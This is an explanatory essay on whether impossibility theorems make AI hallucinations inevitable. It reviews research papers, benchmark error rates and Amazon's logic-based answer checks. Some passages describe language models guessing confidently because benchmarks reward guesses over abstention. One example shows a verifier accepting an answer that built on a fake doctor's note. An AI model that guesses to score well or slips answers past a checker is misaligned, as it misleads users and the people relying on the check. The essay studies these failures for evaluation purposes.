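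A single yes-or-no question with a definite answer can't be undecidable in the technical sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. The difficulty is knowing which program is right. Turing noted that, although there is no general process for identifying circle-free machines, it is often possible to show that certain classes of machines are circle-free.

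Professional rules are often much simpler than this. A rulebook that gives a definite answer for each of a finite number of inputs is decidable, because a program could store every answer in a table. In the earlier example of the woman who sold her flat, the exemption depended on how many of the previous 60 months she had lived there. If it also depended on whether she ran a business from one of the rooms, there would be 61 × 2 = 122 cases, which an accountant could list in an afternoon.

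Even a short rulebook can be undecidable when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Robinson arithmetic has seven axioms, but no program can decide for every statement whether it follows from them, because statements that use both addition and multiplication can describe what any program does. Arithmetic with addition alone also concerns infinitely many numbers, but it can't describe every program and is decidable.

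### Do Gödel and Turing make AI errors inevitable?

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on hallucination, argues that these theorems make hallucinations unavoidable, however developers change a model's design or training data. It defines a hallucination as any response that is not an acceptable answer to the question.

They are right about a system that must answer "halts" or "runs forever" to every halting question. It would get infinitely many wrong, because a programmer could correct any finite number of errors with a stored list and would then have a program that answers every halting question correctly, which is impossible. But a system that is free to abstain need not get any wrong. The stored list and calculator that Kalai and colleagues describe is such a system. Under the definition in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, its "I don't know" would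 count as a hallucination unless the set of acceptable answers included it, but it would not mislead anyone.

The survey's argument from Gödel treats a language model as a formal system, which derives theorems from axioms by fixed rules. But a language model selects likely tokens, and it may assert a statement to one user and its negation to the next. Even if a model did count as a formal system, the theorem would show only that it can neither prove nor disprove some statements, and failing to prove a statement is different from asserting a false one.

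Li and colleagues also appeal to Gödel's second theorem, according to which a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. They infer that models cannot avoid contradicting themselves, but this doesn't follow. The standard axioms of arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency either, and nobody has found a contradiction in them.

They argue from Turing that no model can always identify what a user means, because a program that could do so would also solve an undecidable problem about whether a machine accepts a given input. The argument needs a way to turn every question of that kind into a question about a user's meaning that has the same answer, as the proof of Rice's theorem does with the tax program, but they don't provide one.

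Finally, they argue that a model can't choose the best response because there are infinitely many to compare. But a calculator finds the right sum without comparing it to every other number. Developers can also cap response length, which makes the number of possible responses finite and ensures that the model stops.

So Gödel's and Turing's theorems alone do not make AI errors inevitable in law or medicine. The survey also cites theorems about what models can learn, but those theorems rest on different assumptions.

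### Four other reasons why a claim resists proof

Apart from the limits of computability, a claim can be impossible to prove because the evidence is missing or because it is about the future. If two people remember a phone call differently and there is no recording or note of it, nobody can prove what they agreed, even with a faster computer. For a claim about the future, people can estimate a probability but have to wait for the answer.

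The words may also be vague, so two people who know all the facts can still disagree about whether a word applies. Some questions also depend on judgement. Two doctors can agree about a treatment's effects and about the meaning of every word in the patient's notes, but disagree about whether two more months of life are worth the pain the treatment causes.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the vagueness of legal rules in borderline cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Rule-makers can't foresee every case, and general words don't settle the unforeseen ones. Hart thought that a court faced with such a case has to choose, and in doing so makes a little new law.

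Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, disagreed. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he argued that the law contains principles as well as rules, and that these principles can give a hard case a right answer even when the rules don't settle it. One of his examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills did not exclude murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin accepted that lawyers may be unable to prove the right answer to one another, but he denied that this means there isn't one.

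If Hart is right, the law does not yet contain an answer about roller skates, so an AI system can at best predict what a court will choose. On Dworkin's view, the system's answer may already be true or false, but there is no agreed procedure for confirming which. On either view, a company that sells computer-generated proofs can prove that the park rule bans skates only after somebody has decided that "vehicle" includes them, which is the question in dispute.

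### Eight claims from professional work

Most claims that professionals dispute are empirical or evaluative, and very few are undecidable in the technical sense. Two examples from each of the four domains show what could settle such claims.

A lawyer writes that "the last day to appeal is 24 March 2026". If her client received the judgment on 3 March and the rules allow 21 days, counting from the day after, a program can settle the claim by arithmetic. If the other side disputes the deadline, they are probably disputing when the judgment arrived, which a delivery record could settle. She also writes that "the landlord gave reasonable notice of the repairs". Records can show that he gave two days' notice, but "reasonable" has no precise boundary, so a court would have to judge whether two days was enough. Its ruling would settle the matter for the parties unless a higher court overturned it.

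"This patient is allergic to penicillin" is an empirical claim, but often the only record of the allergy is a rash that a parent remembers from decades ago. An allergy test can settle the question well enough to act on, though tests are sometimes wrong. "This patient should have the operation" depends partly on evidence, since clinical trials can estimate her chances of surviving and recovering. It also depends on how much risk she should accept for the chance to walk without pain, which is a judgement that trials can't settle and that is largely hers to make.

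A fund manager claims that "no company makes up more than 10% of the fund". A program can check this by division if it has a list of the holdings and their prices, and if someone supplies a rule for whether two subsidiaries of one parent count as one company. A program can't yet settle the claim "This borrower will not default in the next five years", because it is about the future. A lender can estimate the probability of default and test its estimates against many past loans, but it can't be certain about this borrower until the borrower defaults or the five years end.

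"This drone's software never releases a weapon without the operator's command" is the only one of the eight that comes from an undecidable class. Under Rice's theorem, no method can check this property in every possible program, but engineers may still be able to prove it for this one. Their proof would cover only the code, so a faulty switch could still send the command when nobody has pressed it.

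The last claim is that "an attack on this bridge would cause excessive harm to civilians". International humanitarian law prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Surveillance can improve the estimate of how many people will be on the bridge. But civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, so a commander has to weigh them by judgement, and may later have to defend that judgement in court.

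## Do the impossibility theorems show that AI errors cannot be eliminated?

Since 2023, researchers have proved several theorems showing that language models must make certain errors, each under its own assumptions. Many professional tasks don't meet those assumptions, but journalists and some researchers have cited such results as proof that hallucinations can't be eliminated.

### A truth that contradicts the model

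Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that returns an output for any string of text, and the truth as a function *f* that gives the one correct output for each string. This function is computable, meaning that some program can calculate it. The model learns from examples of strings paired with their correct outputs. By the paper's definition, the model hallucinates if it gets at least one string wrong no matter how many examples it has seen.

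The proof uses the same diagonal method as Turing's. Xu and colleagues list every model in some group, at every stage of its training, and every possible question. They then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. If model 2 answers "14 days" to question 2, the correct answer might be "15 days". Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. To make each model wrong infinitely often, they make the correct answer to question 100 differ from the answers of all the first 100 models, and do the same for every other question number. A single model counts as a list of one, so the result covers every computable model, whatever its design or training data.

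However, the proof fixes the model first and then constructs a truth that contradicts its answers, whereas Parliament did not write the rules on eviction to contradict a model. The constructed truth is itself computable, so some other program gets every question right. The theorem therefore rules out a universal learner, a single procedure that could learn any computable truth from examples. It doesn't identify a question about tenancy law or drug doses that a model must get wrong.

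Xu and colleagues also give more concrete examples. They point out that every existing model answers in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. That is too little time for some tasks, such as listing every 50-letter string that uses only *a* and *b*, of which there are about 10¹⁵. But a model that replied "that list is too long to print" would also be hallucinating under their definition, because its output would not be the list.

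The theorem does not apply to a system that gets information about the truth from a source other than examples, such as a database, a calculator or programmed rules. Abstaining helps less. Developers can have a model answer "I don't know" as often as they like, but any answer it does give to a question outside its training data would be wrong under some possible truth, so examples alone never prove the answer to a new question. The pension program described earlier could answer with certainty only because its designers assumed that a single age decided every claim.

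Xu and colleagues conclude that without external aids or human control, language models cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision. That goes further than their proof, because if a decision depends on a fixed and finite set of cases, a model could learn the right answer to every one of them.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept and strengthen the diagonal argument. They prove that there is a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. This truth can't be computable, because a program that computed it would never err on it. They also prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, developers can make the probability of an error as close to zero as they like.

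These results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a very small probability of being asked. Suppose a model gets every question longer than 10,000 words wrong and every other question right. There are infinitely many questions that long, but if users send one for every million shorter ones, the error rate is about one in a million.

The proof requires some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. There are only finitely many texts up to any given length, so a developer who knows a length that nearly all questions fall below has a finite problem to solve. That problem may still be enormous, since 26 letters and a space can form about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about patterns in language or in the truth, so in the worst case a model can't infer the answer to a new question from the answers to old ones. Their result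 shows that the diagonal argument doesn't prevent a low error rate, but not that any existing model is close to one.

They sensibly conclude that a company can't excuse its system's frequent errors by citing a theorem about infinitely many inputs, because those errors come from the system's data or algorithm.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contains a theorem about error rates that is more relevant to a buyer. It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. A hallucination here is a plausible but false statement about such a fact.

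They assume that the model is roughly calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, about that often in real text.

Suppose a fifth of the training documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else in the training data. A method that goes back to Turing uses this share to estimate how often a new document will contain a fact missing from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore generate statements that aren't in the training data about a fifth of the time. It can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

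In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ *m* − *c* − 300 × *F*/*H* − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents; *m* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*; *c* measures how far the model is from being calibrated; and *F*/*H* is the ratio of true facts to possible hallucinations.

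With 100 million documents and 20 million facts that appear once, *m* is 20%. If there are a million possible hallucinations for every fact, the third term is 0.03% and the last is 0.07%. A perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate at least 19.9% of the time. If *c* were 15%, the minimum would fall to 4.9%, and if *c* were above 20%, the theorem would allow a model with no hallucinations.

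The theorem also assumes error-free training data, no prompt, and unseen statements that are, on average, equally likely to be true. It assumes too that no unseen statement is far more probable than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this last assumption, the error term grows with the number of training documents, so with enough documents the bound rules nothing out.

Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. Post-training reduces hallucinations by making the model less calibrated. A model that declines to guess what a stranger ate for lunch is badly calibrated in their sense, because writers rarely stop to say they don't know something, but most users would prefer it to one that guesses.

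They also find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear repeatedly, or about arithmetic, where a rule gives the answer. Titles of published articles, for instance, usually appear in several places. The same is probably true of most reported court judgments, so a developer can't use the theorem to excuse a legal research tool that invents one. The developer also can't use it to excuse a tool that misstates a document its user has supplied, since the output can be checked against the document.

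### Why generating is harder than classifying

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extended this result to other kinds of error and to models that receive questions and can abstain. They did this by comparing the task of generating a valid statement with the task of classifying statements as valid or invalid. Half of the statements to be classified come from error-free training text, and half are random errors.

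Any language model can do the second task. If there are *E* possible errors, it classifies a statement as valid when it gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*. Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* is the number of valid statements and *δ* is the model's miscalibration at that threshold. If a model misclassifies 10% of the statements, it will therefore generate errors about 20% of the time, less the two small terms.

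The proof covers both kinds of classifier error. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/*E* and will sometimes generate it. If the classifier rejects true statements that make up 10% of real text, a calibrated model must still give about 10% of its probability to the statements the classifier rejects. Each true statement among these has a probability of at most 1/*E*, so together they account for very little of that 10%, and false statements must account for the rest.

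This version also works for birthdays, which the earlier formula did not. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the term 300 × *F*/*H* comes to 82% and leaves almost nothing of the bound. The new theorem replaces that term with 2/364, or about 0.5%. With 100 million training examples, a fifth of them birthdays that appear only once, a calibrated model must get at least about 18% wrong. By contrast, models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear repeatedly in training text.

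Some errors have a different cause, which better models can remove. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. It gives the example of a system with a stored list of answers and a calculator, which can avoid hallucinating by abstaining from all other questions.

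### The same question in different words

A doctor expects an AI to give the same answer however she phrases her question. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) call this consistent reasoning in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. They prove that an AI that always answers and tries to reason consistently will be wrong infinitely often on some problems in basic arithmetic.

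In one example, an AI has to choose how long to give each of two chemotherapy treatments so that the patient receives a dose of 1 in the shortest total time. If the treatments deliver the drug at rates of 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the answer is two seconds of the faster treatment and none of the slower. If the rates are equal, any split between the two is equally good.

A sentence can describe a number by giving a program that calculates it to any desired accuracy. Suppose the programs for both rates print 0.5000 and keep going. However many digits the AI reads, it can't rule out a difference in a later one. This can cause an error when the question contains a copy of the AI's own program. In one such question, one rate is exactly one half, and the program for the other prints the digits of one half while it runs the AI on this same question. As soon as the AI chooses a treatment, the program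 changes a later digit to make that choice wrong.

Paradoxically, a specialised program can answer all of these problems correctly if each one always comes in the same words. Bastounis and colleagues show that a consistent system can also avoid errors if it may abstain. The user sets a time limit, and the system returns either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". Such a system is sound, because every answer it gives is correct, but not complete, because it abstains on some problems whatever the time limit. In the treatment example, it could calculate both rates to more and more digits and answer once they differ. If the rates are equal, it always abstains; otherwise, it answers if the time limit is long enough.

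Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no method, even a randomised one, can detect these errors on all inputs with a probability above one half. They infer that a human-like AI cannot be "almost sure" of its answers. But the proof concerns all inputs, so a checker that fails on specially built questions could still be right 99% of the time on the ones doctors ask. Hospitals also write infusion rates as short decimals, which any computer can compare. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that tests should reward abstention. It doesn't apply the theorem directly to language models, because it doesn't claim that current models are consistent in the required sense.

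### Certifying support instead of truth

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each trying to influence the answer. Ideally, the components would report their information truthfully, all the relevant ones would take part, the model would add no confidence beyond what they supplied, and the answer would be the best available. He proves that no way of combining their reports can meet all four conditions when the components compete over the same fact. The proof relies on a theorem from auction economics that payments that make honest bidding the best strategy cannot always add up to zero.

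Another version of Karpowicz's argument uses probabilities. Suppose one component gives the word that actually comes next a probability of 90%, another gives it 10%, and the model averages them to 50%. A standard penalty for a forecast is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The components' penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20, but the model's penalty is 0.69. Karpowicz interprets the gap of 0.51 as confidence that the components did not supply. There would be no gap if both components gave the word the same probability.

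However, Karpowicz acknowledges that a gap of this kind doesn't make an answer false, and that excess confidence can accompany a correct answer. His theorem therefore doesn't rule out a system that makes no factual errors.

His distinction between support and truth is more useful for judging a guarantee. The truth lies outside the model, and he argues that in the worst case no internal signal can certify it. But if someone outside the model decides what counts as evidence, a program can, under certain conditions, check that an answer doesn't go beyond what that evidence implies. An answer that passes is grounded in the evidence but may still be false, so the program would accept the landlord's mistaken "28 days" in the earlier eviction example.

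### Why models still guess

Abstaining avoids many of these results, but developers don't train models to do it more. Kalai and colleagues blame tests on which a guess can earn a point but "I don't know" cannot. In their 2025 paper, they examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested whether this scoring discourages improvements in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They also tried a simple fix, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. The fix reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

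The researchers then added the scoring rules to each question, with settings equivalent to losing 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for an error. Under these rules, every model scored higher with the fix. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the fix, so they would have done better by declining every question. This suggests that developers could reduce much of the guessing, though the experiment covers only short factual questions.

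### Measured errors and abstentions

AA-Omniscience, the factual recall test introduced earlier, counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best net score (right minus wrong) rose from 13 at launch to 54 by October 2026, although Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy.

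Readers can also use the published figures to calculate how often a model was wrong. For example, Artificial Analysis reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and had a net score of 20, so it must have got 37% wrong. The table gives approximate results for three models. GPT-5.5 was tested on the older version of the test, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

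| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October 2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October 2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Carbon gave about 9 percentage points fewer right answers than Fable, but about 17 points fewer wrong ones. Which is better depends on how much harm an error does. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost nine, Fable would score 68 − 9 × 22 = −130, while Carbon would score above zero. Fable might decline more questions if the instructions stated that penalty, as the models in the SimpleQA experiment did.

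Gemini 4 Argon went further in the same direction, giving a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it did not get right. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46. That means Argon got at most about 48% of the questions right and declined or only partly answered at least half. It still got between 2% and 4% of all the questions wrong.

These figures show that the best general models still make errors on open-ended factual questions, and that the models with the fewest errors leave many questions unanswered. The figures measure what models can recall, so they don't show how often the same models would be wrong with a search engine or a database.

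### Open-ended questions and bounded tasks

Suppose a company promises that its legal assistant will answer every question correctly and never abstain. People will ask about facts that appear in only one document or in none, such as the day a letter arrived, and the assistant will have to guess. The company can't know in advance that every guess will be right, so it has no basis for the promise. If the assistant is allowed to abstain, a promise of no errors could be true, but a buyer would need to know what share of questions it answers.

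Suppose another company sells a program that applies the tax exemption for the sale of a flat, and promises fewer than one error in 10,000 answers. A table can hold the answers to all 122 cases counted earlier, so the program doesn't need to infer any of them from examples. If the company trains a model instead, it can show the model every case thousands of times, so that no case is seen only once. The number of months is a whole number between 0 and 60, so comparing it with the limit of 24 is easy.

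None of the theorems prevents the second company from keeping its promise. The promise could still fail in the ways described earlier for the tax assistant, but a buyer would have to inspect the program and test it on real sellers' questions to find out.

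## What does a machine-checked proof of an answer establish?

A system that checks answers with logic works in three steps. First, it translates the rules and the answer from ordinary language into formal logic. Next, a solver or proof checker decides whether the answer follows from the rules. Finally, the system states the result in words. The mathematical guarantee covers only the second step. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides the work in the same way, and its proof that a user can get the right answer assumes that the translation is faithful.

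AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example about parental leave. A rule grants leave to full-time employees who have worked for more than 12 months. An employee writes that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and a chatbot replies that she is eligible. A language model turns her two statements into premises and the chatbot's reply into a claim. The solver then looks for a case where the rule and premises are true but the claim is false. There isn't one, so the claim follows. If there were one, the solver could return it as a counterexample.

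A solver can also produce a proof that a separate program checks, so a buyer doesn't have to trust the solver. But that proof is about a formula, and it doesn't establish that the employee has worked there for 18 months, that the rule is still in force, or that the formula means the same as the handbook.

### How Amazon's checks translate a policy

Unlike most sellers of such systems, AWS has published both the limits of its Automated Reasoning checks and a study of their errors, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025). Amazon's research site has a version by An, Bayless and colleagues.

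A customer uploads a document. Language models go through it one passage at a time, extracting variables, such as months of service, and the rules that connect them. The system then merges variables with similar descriptions and combines the rules. From one 274-page document, it produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. An and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to inspect large numbers of interacting rules.

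This only works if the document is clear. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* gives "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" as an example of a sentence that is too vague. Its example of a clear rule makes full-time staff eligible for parental leave if they have worked for the company for at least 12 months without a break.

Even the clear sentence can be translated wrongly. If "at least 12" becomes "more than 12", the solver can't confirm the correct answer that someone with exactly 12 months' service is eligible. The sentence also makes some employees eligible without excluding the others. If it is translated literally, nothing follows about an employee with six months' service, so the solver can't refute a chatbot's answer that she is entitled to leave. The formal rule would need to use "if and only if". Most readers would take the handbook to mean that, but someone has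 to choose that reading before the solver runs.

AWS offers customers some help reviewing these choices. A "fidelity report" links each rule to the sentences it is based on and scores how accurately the rules represent the document. Customers can also write test questions and compare the results with what they expected. These tools help people find mistakes, but they don't prove that none remain.

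Several language models separately translate the user's question and the chatbot's answer. A solver compares the translations, and the system calculates a confidence score from the share that agree in meaning. An and colleagues tested a version with three models, all of which had to agree by default. Comparing translations can reveal a mistake made by one model, but not one made by all of them. For example, AWS warns that if a variable's description doesn't specify months, the models may not convert "2 years" to 24. If all three entered 2, the confidence score would be perfect even though the solver would be using the wrong number.

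There are seven possible verdicts. The examples in this table assume a policy that grants leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months' service and to nobody else.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and the premises | Full-time, 18 months: "You are eligible" |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them | Full-time, 6 months: "You are eligible" |
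| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | 18 months, working hours not mentioned: "You are eligible" |
| Impossible | The premises contradict each other or the rules | "I work full-time and also part-time" |
| Translation ambiguous | The models' translations disagree | "I've worked here on and off for two years" |
| No translations | Some or all of the text matches no variable | "My manager is very kind" |
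| Too complex | The text or the reasoning exceeds the system's limits | A long answer involving exponents |

An and colleagues use a park's price list to show the strength of the middle step. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount, and anyone with a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission with credits, which cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar, but using them caps the discount at 25%. Tax adds 10%.

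A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly answers that she can't. Without credits, she can't afford it, because the discounted admission of $22.50 rises to $32.50 with the fee and $35.75 with tax. With credits, the admission is higher, at about $38.13, but she can cover $15 of it with credits that cost her $9, which brings her total, including tax, to $35.34. The solver found this possibility and returned "satisfiable". Two Claude models from 2025 approved the chatbot's answer, with plausible reasoning.

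According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the product works only in US English, can't detect off-topic answers and doesn't protect against text written to manipulate the system. It returns verdicts without blocking anything, so the customer's software has to decide what to do with a bad answer. An and colleagues add that tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are hard to formalise without human review, and that each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

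### The fake doctor's note

The same AWS guide gives an example of an answer that could pass when it shouldn't. A student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The verdict might be "valid" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. Suppose the rule allows late homework from any student with a doctor's note. The translation records that the student has a note but omits that it is fake, so the solver correctly concludes from the translation that the student can submit the homework late.

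AWS's page on concepts adds that the system will probably list "fake doctor's note" as text it couldn't translate, and it advises customers to treat such text as a warning. But a programmer could easily write software that checks only for the word "valid" and misses the warning, especially after reading AWS's reference page *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningValidFinding*, which describes the claims in a valid finding as "definitively true". And if the student doesn't mention that the note is fake, the system has no untranslated text to list.

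A language model may also contradict a sound verdict when it words the final answer. A system can avoid this by printing the verdict directly, as Huang and Deng explain.

### What "over 99% soundness" measures

Bayless and colleagues claim a soundness of over 99% and define the term, whereas AWS advertises an accuracy of "up to 99%" without defining it. A checker is normally called sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. The paper instead defines soundness as 1 minus the share of all checked answers that were wrong but accepted.

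Right answers therefore count towards the score, and a checker can score well without being useful. A checker that rejects every answer scores 100%, and one that accepts every answer scores 99% if only 1% of the answers are wrong. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts.

They tested the checks on questions about 59 policy documents from ConditionalQA, an existing dataset in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. They kept 377 right answers and added 186 cases that a checker should not accept. They made most of these from right answers by removing a condition, reversing the conclusion or combining contradictory conditions. They ran all 563 cases three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, 1,131 of them about right answers. Nobody corrected the extracted rules before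 the test.

When all three translations agreed, the checks accepted 179 answers, of which 169 were right and 10 were wrong. Ten errors in 1,689 decisions gives 99.4% soundness, but about one "valid" verdict in 18 (5.6%) was wrong. The checks left 962 of the 1,131 right answers (85%) unverified.

The table compares this result with three alternatives from the same test. LINC is an earlier system that translates text for a theorem prover. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given the policy and produced a verdict without a formal proof.

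| Method | Right answers accepted (of 1,131) | Wrong answers accepted (of 558) | Wrong, as a share of accepted | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 99.9% |

The judge accepted almost four times as many right answers as Amazon's checks with three translations, and its acceptances were only slightly less reliable. So on this test, the proof step added much less reliability to accepted answers than the word "proof" suggests. A solver accepts only claims that follow from its formulas, so the ten errors must come mainly from the translation or the dataset's labels. An and colleagues point out that the altered answers may differ from the mistakes chatbots make.

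Human review improved the results in a smaller study of Ryanair's refund policy. With automatically extracted rules, the checks accepted 11 of 44 right answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After a person spent several hours correcting the rules, the checks accepted 20 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. This is encouraging, but with only 18 wrong answers tested, the result is consistent with the checks accepting up to about 15% of wrong answers in general. About two-thirds of the test questions had also played a part in the corrections.

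The review also exposed faults in the policy. The policy says a delay of at least five hours may qualify for a refund, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim. It also begins by refusing refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions much later. The extraction had missed that these were exceptions, so the system returned "impossible" when a chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been denied boarding that she could have a refund.

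To reduce the number of unverified answers, Amazon sends the checker's verdict back to the chatbot, which revises its answer and tries again. With policies from six businesses, three rounds raised the share of answers the checker accepted as "valid" from 9% to 46%. Some of those answers may be wrong, and repeated attempts give a wrong answer more chances to pass. But on 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer, the checker accepted only one answer after up to ten rounds, while four methods that relied on a language model's judgement accepted between 9 and 14.

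### The same checker with different starting errors

The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on how many answers were wrong before the check. As an illustration, a checker might receive 10,000 answers and pass 1% of the wrong ones and 40% of the right ones.

If 10% of the answers are wrong, the checker accepts 10 of the 1,000 wrong answers and 3,600 of the 9,000 right ones, so about 0.3% of the accepted answers are wrong. If half of the answers are wrong, the same checker accepts 50 wrong answers and 2,000 right ones, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to about 2.4%. Soundness by Amazon's measure barely changes, from 99.9% to 99.5%, but an answer marked "valid" is almost nine times as likely to be wrong in the second case.

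A third of the cases in Amazon's test were wrong, which may be a higher share than a good chatbot would produce. If 10% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, and the checks accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in that test, about 1.3% of the accepted answers would be wrong. A buyer therefore needs to know the chatbot's own error rate on the questions its users ask.

### How often a translation is faithful

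Early language models were poor at formalisation. Huang and Deng cite a study in which a then-strong model perfectly formalised only 38 of 150 randomly chosen statements. Models have since improved a great deal, but recent results vary too much by model and task for a single rate to be meaningful.

In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) measured faithfulness on access control policies, which control who may open which files in a cloud service. These policies are written in a formal language, so a program can determine exactly whether two of them allow the same requests. The researchers asked each model to explain 587 policies in English and then, in a new conversation, to rebuild each policy from the model's own explanation. Depending on the model, the rebuilt policy was equivalent to the original in 36.0% to 93.7% of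 cases for reasoning models and 15.4% to 45.8% for models without reasoning.

Grok 3 had the best result, and newer models have long overtaken it, so success rates may be higher today. But Grok 3 still rebuilt about one policy in 16 wrongly from its own explanation, and a handbook written by a human resources department may be harder to interpret. A reviewer who read only the English might also have missed the errors. When the reasoning models explained their rebuilt policies, the new explanations were 91% to 96% similar to the old ones, even for a model that often rebuilt the policy wrongly.

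Running a solver on the translation doesn't reliably expose a mistake either. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives the example of a formula in which "greater than" has become "less than". A solver can find values that satisfy each version, so it returns the same verdict for both. A stronger test uses a solver to check whether the translation and a reference formula imply each other, but someone must already have accepted the reference formula as right. Amazon's checks compare the meanings of the three translations, so they would catch the mistake if one model reversed the sign but not if all three did.

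For the same reason, *LeanSide* (2026) graded translation and judgement separately when it tested a system that checks students' written proofs. Experts reviewed 137 proofs, 57 of which contained at least one wrong step, and recorded whether the translation kept the student's meaning and whether the system judged the student's step correctly. If a student's mistake were corrected in translation, the checker would approve a proof the student hadn't written.

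Formal tools can also help people check what a set of rules means. Vatsa and colleagues built one that calculates exactly which requests a policy allows and then has a language model simplify the description. A program compares the simplified version with the exact one and falls back on the exact one if they differ too much. In a study of 41 people, mostly software engineers and graduate students, the hardest task was to list what access a revised policy had removed. The right answer was none, because the two policies were worded differently but allowed the same requests. Only 16 people (39%) got it right with the raw text, compared with 38 (93%) with the tool.

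Everyone saw the raw text first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers estimated that practice alone would have brought the number to about 28 or 29. The study shows how easily a reader can misjudge a set of rules without the tool's help. It doesn't show that people can spot a bad translation from English, because the tool starts from a policy that is already formal.

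### When the statement is already formal

In mathematics, a researcher can state the claim in a formal language from the beginning. Lean, the proof language mentioned earlier, has a small core program that checks every step of a proof. A reader who trusts that program needs to check only the definitions and the theorem's statement, which may run to a few lines when the proof runs to thousands. A theorem about whole numbers doesn't depend on a handbook or a doctor's note, so the formula can't leave out anything about the outside world. The statement can still contain a mistake. For instance, someone might define a term so narrowly that nothing satisfies it, and then prove a theorem that is true only because no object fits the definition.

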